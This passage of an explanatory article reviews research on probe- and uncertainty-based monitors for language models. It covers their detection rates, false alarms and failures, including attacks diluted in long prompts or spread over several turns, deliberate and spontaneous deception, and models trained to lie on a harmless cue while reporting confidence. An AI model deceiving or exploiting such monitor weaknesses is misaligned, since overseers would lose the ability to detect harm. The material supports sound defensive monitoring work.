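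| Attention to the question relative to the answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

On familiar datasets, none of the more elaborate features beat the averaged hidden states. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network helped weak features but did little for strong ones, and it generally made transfer worse. The better probes were close to their final AUROC with 128 to 256 labelled answers, so more labels helped them little.

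Changing the format hurt performance far more. The attention feature fell almost to chance, although it had transferred well between datasets of the same format. *Internal variance* held up best. It consists of three numbers: how much the direction of the hidden state differs between layers, how widely the layers' activations spread, and the entropy of the output. A probe with only three inputs can learn little that is specific to one dataset, which probably explains its stability.

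Srey and colleagues conclude that compressed and probability-based features are more robust. For Qwen3-8B, this is clearly true of internal variance, but the ten highest token probabilities still scored below the averaged hidden states after a change of format. In Gemma-3-12B, the ranking of the features changed substantially. Single-number features were also unstable, because a linear probe on one number can only learn whether higher or lower values mean "wrong", and probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite directions. Entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.42 after a change of format, which is worse than guessing.

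How the answers were labeled also mattered. A common method marks an answer as right if it shares enough words with the reference answer. On a set of science questions, labels from one version of this method matched a human's on only 55% of answers, while labels from a language model matched on 94%. Probes trained on the language model's labels were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

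### From short answers to open-ended text

Srey and colleagues then trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets and applied them to longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. Three models wrote the texts, and another model split them into individual claims. Depending on the model and subject, between 5% and 33% of the claims in the eight main test domains were wrong. These are the average AUROCs over those domains:

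| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal variance, trained on short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Best probe trained on short answers | 0.687 | 0.615 | 0.664 |
| Best probe trained on 256 claims from biographies | 0.641 | 0.594 | 0.661 |
| Output entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
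| Semantic entropy from five samples, no training | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The probes remained somewhat informative in new domains without any labels from them. But the best probes, chosen after the results were known, barely improved on output entropy, which needs no probe. Results also varied by subject. The best probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.80 on films and 0.62 on historical events.

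An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for most monitoring. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, a monitor that caught 80% of the wrong claims would also flag about 57% of the right ones. All these figures are somewhat uncertain because the judge had no reference text in these eight domains and had to label claims from its own knowledge.

### Keeping the monitor when the model changes

A probe on a model's own hidden states depends on how that model arranges its activations, which fine-tuning can change. To avoid this, developers can run the finished text through a second model that stays fixed and train the probe on that model's hidden states. Srey and colleagues did this with text from Qwen3-8B. The best probe on the smaller Qwen3-4B had an average AUROC of 0.694, slightly higher than the 0.687 from Qwen3-8B's own hidden states.

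*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) includes a similar comparison for deception. A detector that processed responses with the original model missed about as many deceptive ones as a detector trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

A fixed reader avoids one source of failure, but the updated model may still write in ways that the reader's training data did not cover. The reader must also process the text separately, and it cannot use information found only in the writer's hidden states.

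### Hidden-state monitors in realistic use

Several groups have tested hidden-state monitors on material closer to real use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues looked for invented names, dates and citations in long answers (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical problems (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's monitor for detecting misuse of models for cyberattacks, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection AI's monitor for the same purpose.

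| Monitor | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | 65% to 72% of invented details | 10% of genuine details | Negligible for the linear version |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 43% of high-stakes conversations | 1% of other conversations | About a millionth of a language-model monitor |
| Kramár and colleagues | 91% of short attack requests | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts | Less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor |
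| Alfano and colleagues | 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.44% of harmless sessions | 0.6% to 4.8% less output per second with 64 users |

These rates are not directly comparable because the monitors count different things. For example, a session contains many passages, and one false flag in any of them makes the whole session count as a false alarm.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the monitor is run on. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold using difficult harmless sessions, and at that threshold the monitor flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Even so, if one session in a thousand were harmful and the monitor caught every harmful session, only about 15% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate rose from 0.7% on ordinary prompts to 6.7% on legitimate questions about security. Because real attacks are rare, they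 weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose the threshold.

Single words can also trigger false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91 on datasets unlike its training data, but a high AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language-model monitor caught 55% of high-stakes cases at that rate, so the probe was not unusually weak. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it.

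Long prompts caused the worst failure. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens. It missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of those inside very long prompts, where thousands of harmless tokens outweigh a few harmful ones. A probe that takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens missed only 3% of attacks in very long prompts, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

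Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. With about 25,000 labelled responses, mostly long ones, from several models, a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable weights to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, which came from a language model with web search. In a test, that model found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

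Three of these four monitors were trained on labels that marked the harm itself or the stakes of the conversation, so they do not measure uncertainty. Their results support using hidden states for monitoring, but not using uncertainty as a general warning of harm. The fourth is designed to detect factual errors, and Obeso and colleagues consider it too unreliable for deployment.

### Confident errors and deliberate harm

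Uncertainty signals flag errors that the model is unsure about, so they work worst on confident errors, which readers are least likely to notice. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* by asking each question in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If some version produced the right answer, they classified the original error as a *semantic illusion*. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they classified it as a *confabulation*.

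They then re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error. Confabulations were the hardest errors to detect, but signals from hidden states were more informative about them than signals from the output, so probes may have an advantage here.

A single detection rate can hide how often a detector misses confident errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the errors a model hedges and 30% of those it states confidently. If the two kinds are equally common, it catches 60% overall. If a later version of the model declines to answer the questions it used to hedge on, only the confident errors remain, and the detection rate falls to 30% even though the detector hasn't changed.

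*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on stated confidence alone. Its probes could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence depended only on whether the final output looked plausible. The paper also warns that decoding a model's current state is not the same as predicting what it will do.

Uncertainty signals can miss deliberate harm, because a model that knowingly misleads someone need not be uncertain. If it asserts a claim that it believes has a 5% chance of being true, the entropy of that belief is 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for a belief of 50%. If it repeats the same lie in every sample, its semantic entropy is zero. A model that helps someone break into a server may say nothing false and be sure of every command.

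In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be correct and how firmly they could defend them, two things that a confidence score can mix up. When the models gave deceptive answers, they often reported low belief that the answers were correct but a much stronger willingness to defend them. People who compared pairs of deceptive answers said they would be more likely to follow the one with the firmer commitment in 78% of cases.

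Low reported belief detected deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the instructions asked for a false answer, and up to 0.89 when they did not. This signal is useful, but it measures whether the model disbelieves its answer, not whether it is unsure. It also depends on the model reporting its belief honestly. Some models that had learned to answer falsely whenever a harmless cue appeared, such as an informal greeting, reported high belief in those answers.

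Tests of deception detectors can also be too easy. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a hidden-state detector separated truthful answers from instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. For spontaneous deception, which arose without an instruction, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72. In the larger model's test set, 122 of 2,928 deceptive answers were spontaneous. With that mixture, a detector that was perfect on instructed deception and scored 0.53 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of about 0.98.

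Training pressure can also weaken a monitor's signal.

### What uncertainty is still good for

Uncertainty can still help a monitor catch mistakes, since the model is at least partly uncertain when it makes many of them. Catching these mistakes is worthwhile if false alarms cause little disruption, which depends on what happens after an alarm.

Withholding answers that a probe flags also blocks many correct ones. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline whenever their probe's score crossed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

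False alarms do less harm when doubtful cases go to a stronger check, because each one uses only some extra computation. In the opening example, the second check would examine 1,070 outputs instead of 10,000. If it confirmed 95% of the bad outputs and cleared 98% of the good ones, 76 real alarms and about 20 false ones would remain, so nearly 80% of the remaining alarms would be real. People could then review about 96 cases instead of 1,070. These figures assume that the two checks make independent errors.

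Real two-stage systems show similar savings. McKenzie and colleagues sent the 40% of conversations with the least decisive probe scores to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, and did as well as they had by running that model on every conversation. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to a language model and got a lower error rate than with either method alone, though with wide error margins. The uncertainty that matters in these systems is the monitor's own, which appears as a score between clearly harmless and clearly harmful.

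Developers can also use a model's uncertainty to decide how much it should reason about a question. Sarfati and colleagues made a forecasting model answer before reasoning and measured how widely its answers spread. They then let it skip the reasoning on questions where the answers largely agreed, which cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no loss of accuracy. Such a system doesn't catch confident errors, because it skips the reasoning on those questions.

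### Checks before relying on a monitor

The first step is to estimate how common the harm is and calculate what share of alarms would be real. This requires the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, at the threshold the monitor will use. Small samples are not enough to measure that rate. If a monitor raises no alarms on 3,000 harmless outputs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.1%.

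Users should measure how well a safety monitor detects each kind of failure they care about separately, including confidently stated errors and, if deception is a concern, deception that nobody requested. They should also compare the monitor with output entropy and with a classifier that sees only surface features of the text.

The test data should include a task, an answer format and a text length that were absent from training. If the monitor fails on this data, a few hundred labelled examples from the intended setting may fix it. Users should repeat the tests after every model update. If they use an ensemble, they should also check that its members still disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

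Finally, someone has to inspect outputs that the monitor did not flag, because the bad outputs it missed are all among them. In the opening example, 20 of the 8,930 unflagged outputs are bad. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two bad outputs, so even a careful audit would give only a rough estimate of the miss rate.
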